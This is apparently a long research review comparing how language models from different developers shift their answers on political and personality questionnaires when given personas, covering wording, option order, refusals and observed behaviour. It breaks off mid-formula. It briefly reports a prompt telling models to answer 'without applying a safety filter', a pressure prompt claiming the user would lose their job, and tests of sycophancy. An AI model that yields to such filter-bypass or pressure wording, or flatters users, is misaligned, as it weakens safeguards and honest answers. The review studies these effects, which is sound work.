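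*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test in May 2026 on seven models from different developers: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. It used a 70-statement questionnaire similar to 8 Values instead of the PCT. The questionnaire allows neutral answers and scores four axes from 0 to 100: economic, diplomatic, government (liberty versus authority) and society (progress versus tradition).

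Each of the 12 personas was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words describing a character's beliefs. They covered the economic left, the economic right, social libertarians and social authoritarians, each at three strengths from moderate to radical. Each model took the test ten times as each persona and ten times without one. The table shows the variance shares for the two main axes. The last column is 100% minus the other three.

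| Axis | Persona | Model | Persona-by-model interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

The interaction between model and persona was three to seven times as large as the model effect, so the models differed mainly in how they responded to particular personas. Very little of the disagreement was noise. The ADHD experiment gave a similar result once the interaction was separated from the residual.

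Bućan and colleagues accept that the persona share is high partly because they wrote personas from across the political range, but they argue that the design didn't cause the low model share. They are only partly right, because although a model that ignored its personas would have raised the model share, widely spaced personas lower it.

The personas greatly reduced one difference between models, which was how often they gave neutral answers. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 gave neutral answers to 82% of the statements and Gemini to 6%. When the models played a radical economic leftist, only 1.9% of all answers were neutral. Even if a single model gave all of those, only about 13% of its answers were neutral, so the gap between models must have shrunk from about 75 percentage points to about 13 or less.

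The models still moved by different amounts. Their average distance from baseline on the map formed by the economic and society axes ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi and Qwen. The confidence intervals overlap for models next to each other in the ranking, so the exact order isn't reliable. The effect of a stronger description also varied. The radical version of the economic leftist produced less left-wing economic scores than the middle version in five of the seven models, but not in Claude or DeepSeek.

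The models seemed to agree more with each other when the persona was stronger. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the changes in their answers across the 70 statements. For authoritarian personas, the average correlation rose from 0.46 at the moderate strength to 0.79 at the strongest. Some of this agreement shows only that the models understood the statements, since any model playing an authoritarian should agree more with pro-authority statements and less with anti-authority ones. Weak personas also produce small changes, which differences in baseline answers can easily obscure.

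### Does the right-authoritarian label work better?

In the larger Bernardelle study, the right-authoritarian label produced a bigger shift than the left-libertarian one in 13 of 14 comparisons. Most models start on the libertarian left, so they have further to move toward the authoritarian right. The bigger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are more willing to play right-wing authoritarians.

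Bućan and colleagues measured both how far each model moved and how close it came to the relevant end of the scale. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the left-wing one. But the left-wing persona left them 8 points from its end of the economic axis, compared with 11 for the right-wing one. The researchers conclude that the asymmetry comes from the models' starting positions, not from a difference in compliance.

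The figures for the government axis suggest that the models' starting position doesn't fully explain why authoritarian personas moved their scores further than libertarian ones. The models' average started at about 56, where 100 is full liberty. The strongest authoritarian persona lowered it by 50 points, or 89% of the way to the authoritarian end. The strongest libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, or 67% of the way to the other end. The libertarian persona may have been less extreme than the authoritarian one, or the models may have played it more cautiously.

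### Personas that combine two positions

Bućan and colleagues also wrote characters with two strong positions, such as an authoritarian leftist or a free-market libertarian. Four of these characters were for the economic and government axes, and each model took the test five times as each character. A model's four average positions form the corners of a four-sided shape, whose area measures how much of the map the model used. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi covered 31–39% of the map and reached all four requested quadrants. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered 13–15%, and their answers stayed close to their baselines.

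A second set of characters, which combined the economic and society axes, produced the same two groups. This split is the clearest sign in the political experiments that some models' defaults persist under an explicit persona. It would have been hard to predict from the single-position personas, where Claude and Grok moved about equally far (29.2 and 28.8 points). Each combination had only one wording, so the researchers still need to test whether the groups hold with other descriptions.

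On the economic and society axes, all seven models came closer to the target when the persona combined left with progressive views or right with traditional views than when it combined left with traditional views or right with progressive views. The differences ranged from 6 to 13 points. Models that have learned the same political stereotypes would behave this way, but the questionnaire may also contribute, because some of its statements count towards more than one axis.

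### Personas with no stated politics

In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave eight models personas described only by gender, ethnicity or nationality, so the models had to infer each persona's politics. Prompts were as brief as "Suppose you are a woman taking part in a test". The models could only agree or disagree with each PCT statement. The researchers scored the answers on their own scale, from −1 (entirely left or libertarian) to 1 (entirely right or authoritarian).

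They report how far each persona moved a model from its baseline. Adding these shifts to the baselines gives the economic scores the models reached, which the table shows for five of the models.

| Model | No persona | Man | Non-binary person | White person | Person from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.81 | −0.82 | −0.90 | −0.20 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | −0.70 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
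| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.62 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.83 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.92 | −0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Range | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Whether the models' scores moved closer together depended on the persona. Playing a man or a non-binary person narrowed the range of scores, while playing a white person more than doubled it. Almost all of that increase came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which moved 0.61 points to the right. GPT-4.1 mini moved slightly left for this persona, and Llama 4 Scout didn't move at all. The three Gemini models' scores also differed from each other, so the developer alone doesn't explain the differences.

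Löhr and colleagues describe the Llama models as highly resistant to stereotypes because their scores changed so little. For the non-binary persona, the small change may instead be due to the limits of the scale. Llama 4 Scout's score moved by only 0.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.38, but both ended at −1.00, the lowest possible score. Llama 4 Scout started so close to that limit that it had almost no room to move left. It had plenty of room to move right, so its lack of response to the white and American personas is better evidence of resistance.

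Many of the smaller differences could come from a single changed answer. Shifts of 0.08 and 0.10 recur throughout the results, and changing one of about ten or twelve answers on one side of the economic scale would produce a shift of that size. Gemini 2.0 Flash's shift of 0.61 would require at least six changed answers.

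## How much wording and answer format move the scores

A difference between two models' scores means little if rewording the test would change either model's score by as much. Without a persona, a small change in wording can move a model's political compass score more than switching to another developer's model would. Explicit personas move scores much more than wording does, but the same rewording can still affect two models differently.

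### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

The objection goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, in which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed the 12 papers that had given the PCT to language models by February 2024. Only three had tested their results beyond repeating the same prompts. Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for their views on the test's 62 statements in ten nearly identical ways. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling can't explain the differences in the answers. The table shows two of the wordings for each model.

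| Model | What the prompt asked for | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | To "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model's position on the map moved about 3 points. The five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested in English, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, were at most 2.6 points apart.

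Paraphrasing a prompt can create false agreement or false disagreement between models. Mistral and GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points apart when both prompts used "perceives", but only 0.9 points apart when Mistral's prompt used "perspective" and GPT-3.5's used "state". Comparing models across two papers therefore probably means comparing two wordings as well.

Both models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, but GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers across wordings on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

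*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* applied the same ten wordings to small Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 models. Wording significantly affected all four models' economic scores, but its effect on social scores was less consistent. As on the 8 Values quiz, temperature and similar settings made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning also changed the scores, whether the training data was political or neutral. The researchers fine-tuned each model on four political datasets and four neutral ones, then compared its economic and social scores with the original model's. The neutral data produced a statistically significant change in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political data in 24. So a gap between two developers' models on the Political Compass Test needn't come from political content in their training. The paper mainly reports significance tests, which don't show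 how far each factor moves the scores, and it tested the models without personas.

The factor analysis assumes that people would answer the same way regardless of how the questions were framed. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people are also somewhat sensitive to wording, but consider models much more unstable.

### Forced choices and refusals

Ten of the 12 papers in the 2024 review used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four PCT answers. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and none of the ten models they tested answered more than 76% of the statements. The models usually said that an AI has no personal opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. Forceful instructions, including a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job, raised GPT-3.5's rate of valid answers to at least 81% but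 had little effect on GPT-4.

The way researchers handle refusals affects how models compare. Scoring a refusal as neutral pulls models' scores towards the midpoint and makes the models look more alike. Dropping the refused statements leaves the two models with scores based on different questions, which can widen or narrow the gap between them. Debevc and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only the probabilities of the four permitted answers. This method gives a score even to a model that would have declined to answer, so it can hide a real difference between models.

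Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. Compared with multiple choice, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format made both models more likely to agree with any statement, which would make them look more alike than they are.

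Debevc and colleagues ran a newer version of this comparison, having Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models write an answer before choosing an option. When the Qwen models also reasoned before answering, their scores were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than in direct multiple choice. Without the reasoning step, the shifts across both families were about 0.7 points on each axis and could have been due to chance. These estimates are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats. Still, if one model reasons first and another doesn't, their scores could differ because of the reasoning step even if the models would otherwise agree.

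### Option order

A model that ignored the PCT statements and always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. Two models that did this would get identical scores without responding to the content. If only one did, the gap between their scores would be partly due to the order of the options.

Debevc and colleagues averaged each model's results over four arrangements of the options and answer keys, which cancels out habits such as favouring one position. After averaging, a model that responds only to position scores at the centre of the map, so several weak models can appear to agree with one another there. Averaging doesn't remove a tendency to agree with every statement, because a model with that tendency picks the "agree" option wherever it appears.

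### Persona and wording effects in the same experiment

The Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 study by Debevc and colleagues is the best direct comparison of persona and wording effects. They tested four models from each family, first with no persona and then with each of five political personas. For each of these six conditions, they sampled 300 prompts that varied the language, introduction, instructions, answer keys, option order, and length and wording of the persona. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision, which gave 5,400 versions of the test per model.

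An explicit political persona moves scores far more than presentation does. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. Switching the language, one of the most influential presentation changes, often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. A role or biography that only hints at a character's politics would move them less, and wording could then matter about as much as the persona.

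The experiment also shows that some differences between models aren't caused by a particular wording. The table gives the share of answers that pointed towards the persona's position, averaged over all the prompts. Random answers would score 50%.

| Persona | Axis | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | Economic | 84% | 79% | 78% | 74% |
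| Libertarian left | Social | 94% | 89% | 89% | 82% |
| Libertarian right | Economic | 85% | 76% | 81% | 62% |
| Libertarian right | Social | 70% | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| Authoritarian left | Economic | 89% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| Authoritarian left | Social | 53% | 46% | 47% | 44% |
| Authoritarian right | Economic | 77% | 67% | 74% | 57% |
| Authoritarian right | Social | 81% | 75% | 76% | 66% |

Gemma's share is 2 to 19 percentage points higher than the similar-sized Qwen model's in all 16 comparisons. The standard errors are below one point, so most of these gaps are too large to be explained by the sample of prompts.

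Compass coordinates could hide some of these gaps because stronger answers can make up for fewer answers on the persona's side. With the libertarian leftist persona, Qwen 3 14B gave slightly fewer left-wing economic answers than Gemma 3 12B, but it chose a "strongly" option for 85% of the economic statements, compared with Gemma's 64%.

Wording also affects the size of the gap between models, because some models respond to it more than others. Detailed persona descriptions pushed the larger models further towards the economic extremes than short labels did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A large and a small model might therefore score similarly when given a short label but differently when given a detailed description.

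One introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer first, this moved their social scores towards authoritarianism by 0.59 to 3.12 points, depending on the model and whether it reasoned. This single sentence could therefore create a 2.5-point gap between two models that would otherwise score the same. It moved scores in that direction whether or not the persona called for it, and it didn't generally help models play their personas.

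The factor analysis found that temperature had little effect on average scores, but at low temperatures the Qwen models became much more sensitive to the prompt, while the Gemma models changed little. Running each model once at temperature zero therefore removes sampling randomness but makes Qwen's score depend more on the exact wording.

### Question order in personality inventories

The largest test with personality scales is *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item inventory of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the questions in 250 different orders at temperature zero. Larger models' answers varied less, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions had a standard deviation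 above 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale.

A BFI trait score averages about nine questions, so it can be steadier than the individual answers. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per question, the trait score would vary by about 0.1 if the answers changed independently and by up to 0.3 if they all changed together. Many of the baseline gaps between models in the first section are no bigger than that. The gap of more than a point between Mixtral and GPT-4o at "extremely" low agreeableness is much harder to explain with question order, although Tosato and colleagues didn't test those two models.

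Testing 100 paraphrases of each question added significant variability beyond that from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones.

The consistency of a model's scores also depends on whether it can see its earlier answers. When Tosato and colleagues kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, the larger models became more consistent and the smaller ones much less consistent. *Personality at Scale*, a 2024 workshop paper by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, reports that chat history generally increased variability, but reduced it in large models that answered one question at a time. The choice between single questions and batches can therefore make a large and a small model appear to disagree when they don't, especially if each takes the test only once.

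Answers varied less with a Buddhist monk persona than with the default assistant, and more with a persona with schizophrenia. With the same number of runs, models may seem to disagree more about the persona with schizophrenia simply because their averages are noisier. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found that any persona, even "a normal person", made models less consistent between a statement and its negation, except on scales related to the persona, where consistency improved.

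Repeating an identical prompt doesn't reveal most of this variation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), the standard deviation over 50 runs was typically only 2–4% of the average score for five of six models. But a conversation of nine neutral exchanges raised the symptom scores of four of the five models tested with it. A researcher who estimated the noise only from repeated runs would be too confident that a gap between two models was real.

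### Scenarios instead of self-ratings

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tried to reduce these problems by changing the format. Their test, TRAIT, has 8,000 questions about what to do in everyday situations. In one, a person who walks to clear their mind has invited friends along, and the walks have become social instead of peaceful. Two of the four answers reflect a high level of the trait being tested, and two reflect a low level.

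The table compares TRAIT's Big Five questions with two self-report inventories. The figures are averages over eight models, most of them small.

| Measure | BFI | IPIP-NEO (300 items) | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions refused, free text | 53.9% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| Questions refused, multiple choice | 30.8% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Sensitivity to the instructions | 37.2% | 44.5% | 31.6% |
| Sensitivity to option order | 62.0% | 62.3% | 33.5% |
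| Sensitivity to paraphrasing | 22.9% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| High or low persona moved the score the right way | 45.0% | 40.0% | 77.5% |

TRAIT nearly eliminated refusals and roughly halved the effect of option order, but it was no less sensitive to paraphrasing. Some of the improvement may come from the choice between high and low, which gives a model fewer ways to change its answer than a five-point scale.

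The last row matters most for persona experiments. Prompts such as "You are an assistant with high extraversion" moved scores in the requested direction much more often on TRAIT. Models that refuse self-report questions, or choose answers by their position in the list, can seem to ignore a persona they would follow in another format.

TRAIT still needs many questions per trait. Lee, Lim and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each behaviour description. For about half of the agreeableness and extraversion descriptions, the models' answers to the five scenarios split two to three between high and low levels of the trait. A short version of the test could therefore give quite different scores depending on which scenarios it included.

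### Socially desirable answers

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make a good impression, and language models may do something similar. In the experiments by Tosato and colleagues, larger models playing an assistant scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits. Some scores were outside the usual human range. If models from different developers all tend to give admirable answers, their baseline scores will look alike even if the models behave differently.

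An unpleasant persona could have the opposite effect. Lee, Lim and colleagues found that prompts had limited success in producing high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. If some models play such characters less fully than others, their scores will differ even when they interpret the persona the same way.

Calling this an artefact may be too strong, though. Developers train assistants to be kind and reliable, so a high agreeableness score could accurately describe a model's behaviour. The questionnaires alone can't separate the two explanations.

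### Do models keep their order when the wording changes?

Bernardelle and colleagues justify using the PCT partly by citing 2024 work by David Rozado, who found that models' political biases keep their direction across different questionnaires. Defenders of these tests could argue more broadly that rewording moves the scores but leaves comparisons between models intact. Rozado's finding doesn't establish this, because models can all keep leaning left after rewording while their order changes.

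There is better evidence that the order of personas within one model is stable. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 study, changing the language usually left the personas in the same arrangement on the map. A researcher can therefore put some trust in a result showing which of several political characters a model places furthest left.

The order of the models can change when their prompts are worded differently. In Röttger and colleagues' examples, Mistral was to the left of GPT-3.5 on the economic axis in every pairing of wordings, though the smallest gap was only 0.4 points. On the social axis, Mistral was more libertarian than GPT-3.5 when both prompts used "perceives", but less libertarian when GPT-3.5 was asked to "state" its opinion instead. The order stayed the same in this example when both models were given the same wording, but two models are too few to generalise from.

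Models with similar scores are the most likely to switch ranks when the wording changes. In the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, rewording the instructions could move a large model's average position nearly as far as the three large models differed in their response to the right-authoritarian label. The gaps between Gemma and Qwen are better established because they remain after averaging over hundreds of prompts, but some wordings could still reverse the order without this showing in the average. Checking for this would require ranking the models separately under each wording and persona.

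## Whether matching scores carry over to what models write and do

A prompt that says "you are anxious" nearly supplies the answer to the questionnaire item "I worry a lot", but it helps much less in deciding how the character would answer a colleague who has just brought a deadline forward. An anxious person might apologise, ask for reassurance, send a detailed plan or put off replying. The model has to pick one, along with a length, tone and vocabulary, which a five-point scale doesn't measure. So two models can give a character the same neuroticism score and write emails that readers would judge quite differently. They can also give different scores but write the character in much the same way, if one of them avoids the ends of the scale.

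In the ADHD experiment, the models differed more in their written accounts than in their self-reports. Observers saw the symptoms fade over long conversations, while the self-reports hardly changed. Several other studies have looked at what models write or choose when playing a persona, but few compare models from different developers.

### Personas that change self-ratings more than choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 post-trained models. Six had at most 8 billion parameters, and the other six included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model filled in the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and working towards goals), then did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

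| Task | What the model does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties | Risk-taking |
| Word association | Matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Social bias |
| Factual questions | States its confidence in each answer, then states it again on review | Honesty about what it knows |
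| Moral dilemmas | Answers alone, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion | Sycophancy |

Before adding any trait personas, the researchers checked whether self-reports predicted behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, about what chance would give. Across all links, the larger models did somewhat better, with 64% in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen3 result was clearly above 50%. If self-reports predict behaviour in one model but not in another, the same score means different things for the two.

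Han and colleagues then gave the models two personas. They paired an agreeable character with the sycophancy task and a self-regulated character with the card game, and wrote each prompt in three ways. They used regressions to predict from a model's scores whether it had been given the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the prompt. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.38. For the self-regulated character, the same increase in the self-reported score multiplied the odds by 9 to 18, while risk-taking did not significantly predict the persona with any of the prompts.

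The self-report regressions used six traits at once and the behaviour regressions used one measure, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A bigger problem is that the paper tested each persona on only one task. Agreeable people may give way to others more often, but a kind character can also hold to a moral judgement when someone disagrees, so a model that did this wouldn't necessarily be out of character. The finding is good evidence that a trait prompt doesn't reliably produce the behaviour associated with that trait in people, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that personas change only what models say about themselves.

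The analysis also estimated one persona effect for all 12 models together. If the agreeable persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the combined estimate would still be close to zero. So the study can't show whether the models behaved alike under the same persona.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does compare models directly, using simpler choices. It asked 16 models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things, 50 times each. Without a persona, two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, and two different models did so 37% of the time. Different models also agreed less often than copies of one model when given personas based on human participants. A demographic profile barely constrains the choice of a favourite flower, so each model's own habits can still affect its answer. Even so, the models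 agreed with one another more often than people did. Two human participants gave the same answer only 14% of the time.

### Police officers choosing what to do

A situational judgement test describes a realistic situation and asks the respondent to choose an action. *Measure what Matters* used one to test models playing police officers. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios, and a language model produced many variants. Each scenario had six reasonable actions, one for each trait in the HEXACO model of personality, which adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. The personas covered eight types of officer, such as the "Avoider" and the "Reciprocator", and included demographic details and life histories.

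The trait scores from these choices correlated at only 0.25 to 0.35 with scores from a HEXACO self-report inventory. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the scenario scores that self-reports accounted for, which was 6–12%. Two models with matching self-reports could therefore make quite different choices. The paper treats correlations of this size as typical of two valid measures of the same trait, as they often are among people.

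Part of the mismatch may come from the format. An officer can rate himself as both very agreeable and very conscientious, but he can choose only one action per scenario, so every agreeable choice lowers his score on another trait. The scenario scores still seemed useful. For agreeableness, they correlated at 0.70 with scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, compared with 0.51 for the self-reports.

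Scenarios accounted for 38.9% of the variance in choices and personas for 3.8%. The persona figure can't be compared directly with the 92.3% that personas explained in the ADHD self-reports, because those scores were totals over 12 items for three characters with very different symptoms, whereas these are single choices by characters who all do the same job. The officers' trait scores over a whole test were stable, with an ICC above 0.86 across repeated runs.

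The researchers tested several Gemma and Qwen models, but their main results come from Gemma 3 4B. These results show that a persona can shape choices consistently within a model, but not whether another developer's model would make the same choices.

### A persona's job and tone

The rest of a prompt also affects how a model expresses an assigned trait. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play characters in ten-turn dialogues. Each prompt either asked for a high level of one Big Five trait or didn't mention personality. It also made the character a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. For each of the 54 combinations, the researchers generated 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the character's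 traits from the character's lines.

The table shows how much of the variance in the English ratings each part of the prompt explained.

| Trait as rated | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

An instruction to be rational or emotional had about six times as much effect as an instruction to be conscientious on how conscientious a character seemed. An emotional style made the conscientious character seem less conscientious when the prompt set up a casual chat, but not when it had the character selling or buying electronics.

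The trait instructions may look weak for conscientiousness and agreeableness because the prompts specified only high levels. Models tend to score high on both by default, so their scores have little room to rise. Neuroticism starts low, and in casual chat the neurotic character received the maximum rating with every style. Prompts for low agreeableness would probably have produced a much larger effect.

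All the dialogues came from GPT-5.2, so the study provides no direct evidence about other models. But tone had a large effect on the ratings, and if a prompt gives a trait but no tone, each model has to supply its own. A model with a warmer default style could therefore seem more agreeable than another even if both followed the trait instruction equally well.

The study also shows that such comparisons depend on which model does the rating. When OpenAI's o3-mini rated the English dialogues again, its ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. The two judges' average ratings for a combination typically differed by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale, depending on the trait, which is about as much as the ratings differed between English and Japanese. Nagao and colleagues had no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate, so a half-point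 gap between two models on this kind of measure is weak evidence that they differ.

### Five models on one social network

Roytburg and Ippolito compared models from different developers. The users of their simulated network ran on Qwen3-32B, Magistral Small, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4-32B or Gemma 4 31B. Each persona came from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the prompt contained the account's name, self-description and up to five of its old posts. The researchers rotated the personas between models so that differences between characters wouldn't be mistaken for differences between models. In 214 simulations, the users read one another's posts, wrote their own and commented.

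The researchers then trained a simple classifier on word and character patterns in 145,090 posts and comments. From a single text, it identified which model wrote it 92% of the time and which persona the model was using 33% of the time. It still identified the model 90% of the time for personas absent from the training data. Some of the clues were stock phrases, such as "resonates deeply" for GLM-4 and "alright listen" for Magistral.

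The contrast between 92% and 33% makes the personas look weaker than they were. The classifier chose among only five models but 43 personas, so random guessing would identify the model about 20% of the time and the persona 2.3% of the time. A short comment may also contain little about the character. When the researchers pooled each user's posts and used only word patterns, the classifier identified the model 80% of the time and the persona 73%. With one of the other text representations, the persona was slightly easier to identify than the model, at 83% against 79%.

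In a more convincing check, the researchers averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, then found the other combination most similar to it. In 92% of cases, it was the same model playing a different persona. Vocabulary and phrasing therefore depended more on the model than on the persona. The models may still have agreed about the personas' traits, since two models can express the same trait in different words.

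The models also differed in how clearly they expressed a persona. A classifier trained on one model's texts identified the persona 51% of the time for Gemma but 22% of the time for Qwen. Some of this difference may come from how closely each model copied the old posts in its prompt.

### Which users got comments

The second outcome was the number of comments each user received per post. The table shows how much of its variance the model and the persona explained. The last two columns show how well the predictions did on held-out data, where a negative figure means they did worse than guessing the average.

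| Models in the network | Model | Persona | Model, held-out data | Persona, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

With two models, the choice of model predicted comments on held-out data about as well as the persona did, but with four it was clearly the better predictor. The gaps between models were large enough to matter in a simulation, with the same persona averaging 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral.

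It is less clear that mixing more models caused the rise, because the networks also grew from 20 users to 30 and then 40, and the selection of models changed. All the four-model runs in the table included gpt-oss and none included Gemma. Whether a user ran on gpt-oss explained 0.8% of the variance with two models and 28.8% with four, so most of the 31.7% is a gap between gpt-oss and the other models. In further four-model runs with other combinations, gpt-oss usually ranked first. Magistral ranked last in 23 of the 24 runs without Gemma, and Gemma ranked last in 30 of the 39 runs that included it.

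The result also depends on how the network worked and what the researchers counted. They stopped any one model from writing far more than its share of the posts. In a test without this limit, GLM-4 wrote at least 74% of the posts, and gpt-oss received fewer comments than chance would predict instead of more. In the two-model networks, counting total comments instead of comments per post made the persona look more important than the model, because some personas led to more posting.

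Popularity is a poor measure of personality. Longer posts attracted more comments, and length accounted for about half of gpt-oss's lead in the four-model runs. Once the researchers knew the length and style of a user's posts, knowing the model barely improved their predictions. The commenters were also language models, with their own biases. The experiment shows that a model's writing habits persist under a persona and can affect what happens to the character, which is a serious problem for anyone simulating a community. But it isn't evidence that one model made the character kinder or more anxious than another did.

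### An experiment that would measure both

Model choice explained 0.3% of the variance in the ADHD self-reports and 31.7% of the variance in comments per post. These figures come from different experiments, with different outcomes, personas and models, so they do not establish that models agree on questionnaires but diverge in what they do. The ADHD personas were also widely spaced, which raised the share of variance the personas explained, whereas the Moltbook personas had no built-in differences in popularity.

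The ADHD experiment comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same seven models filled in the scale and wrote the accounts. But it covered only one set of symptoms, and the prompts described those symptoms directly.

A better design would give every persona to every model and measure the same trait in two ways. For agreeableness, each model would fill in an inventory as the character and, in separate conversations, respond to several open situations, such as refusing a friend's request or dividing money with a stranger. Raters who didn't know the model or the persona would score these responses using the observer's version of the same inventory. Some raters should be people, and any that are language models should come from developers whose models aren't being compared. Some personas should state the trait and others should leave the model to infer it, and many should have moderate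 levels of the trait. Six models, 50 personas and five runs of each combination would require 1,500 completed inventories and 1,500 responses to each situation.

The researchers should also run each model without a persona, to estimate the baseline carry-over for both measures, and compare the gaps between models in scale points. If the same models playing the same characters showed clearly wider gaps in rated behaviour than in self-reports, comparing unrelated studies could no longer explain the difference.

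## Why models agree under a persona and why differences remain

Two models can agree under a persona simply because both follow an explicit instruction. But if the persona is a rule-following pensioner and both models answer that he or she would want children to learn obedience, they must have made the same inference from the same facts.

Models from different developers most likely give similar scores under the same persona because they learned the same associations from similar text. The remaining differences could come from post-training, which gives each model its own default character and may change how strongly it responds to a persona. Researchers have tested parts of the post-training explanation by altering a model's training or its internal activity, but the evidence for shared associations is mostly correlational.

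### Personas determine models' answers more than people's

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, October 2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 of the participant's answers: country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then took on each persona and answered 15 other survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and obedience. The participants had answered the same 15 questions.

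The persona attributes predicted 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the participants' own answers. These percentages are averages, over the 15 questions, of a statistic called out-of-fold R². To calculate it, the researchers divided the personas into five groups, fitted a regression to four of them and used it to predict the answers in the fifth. They repeated this until every answer had a prediction from a regression that had never seen it. R² compares the errors with those from always predicting the average answer:

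R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average answer)

An R² of 0.73 means the squared errors are 27% as large as they would be without any information about the persona. Testing only on unseen answers keeps a regression with many attributes from scoring higher by fitting noise in its own data.

People answer surveys inconsistently, which lowers their R². But on a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers to explain the whole gap with GPT-5-mini. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, noise made up 39%.

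### Does that make the two models agree?

Suppose we had many pairs of people in which both members shared all 31 attributes. If the attributes explain 19% of the variance, the two members' answers would correlate at about 0.19. For two models playing the same personas, the expected correlation is

correlation = r × √(R² of the first model × R² of the second)

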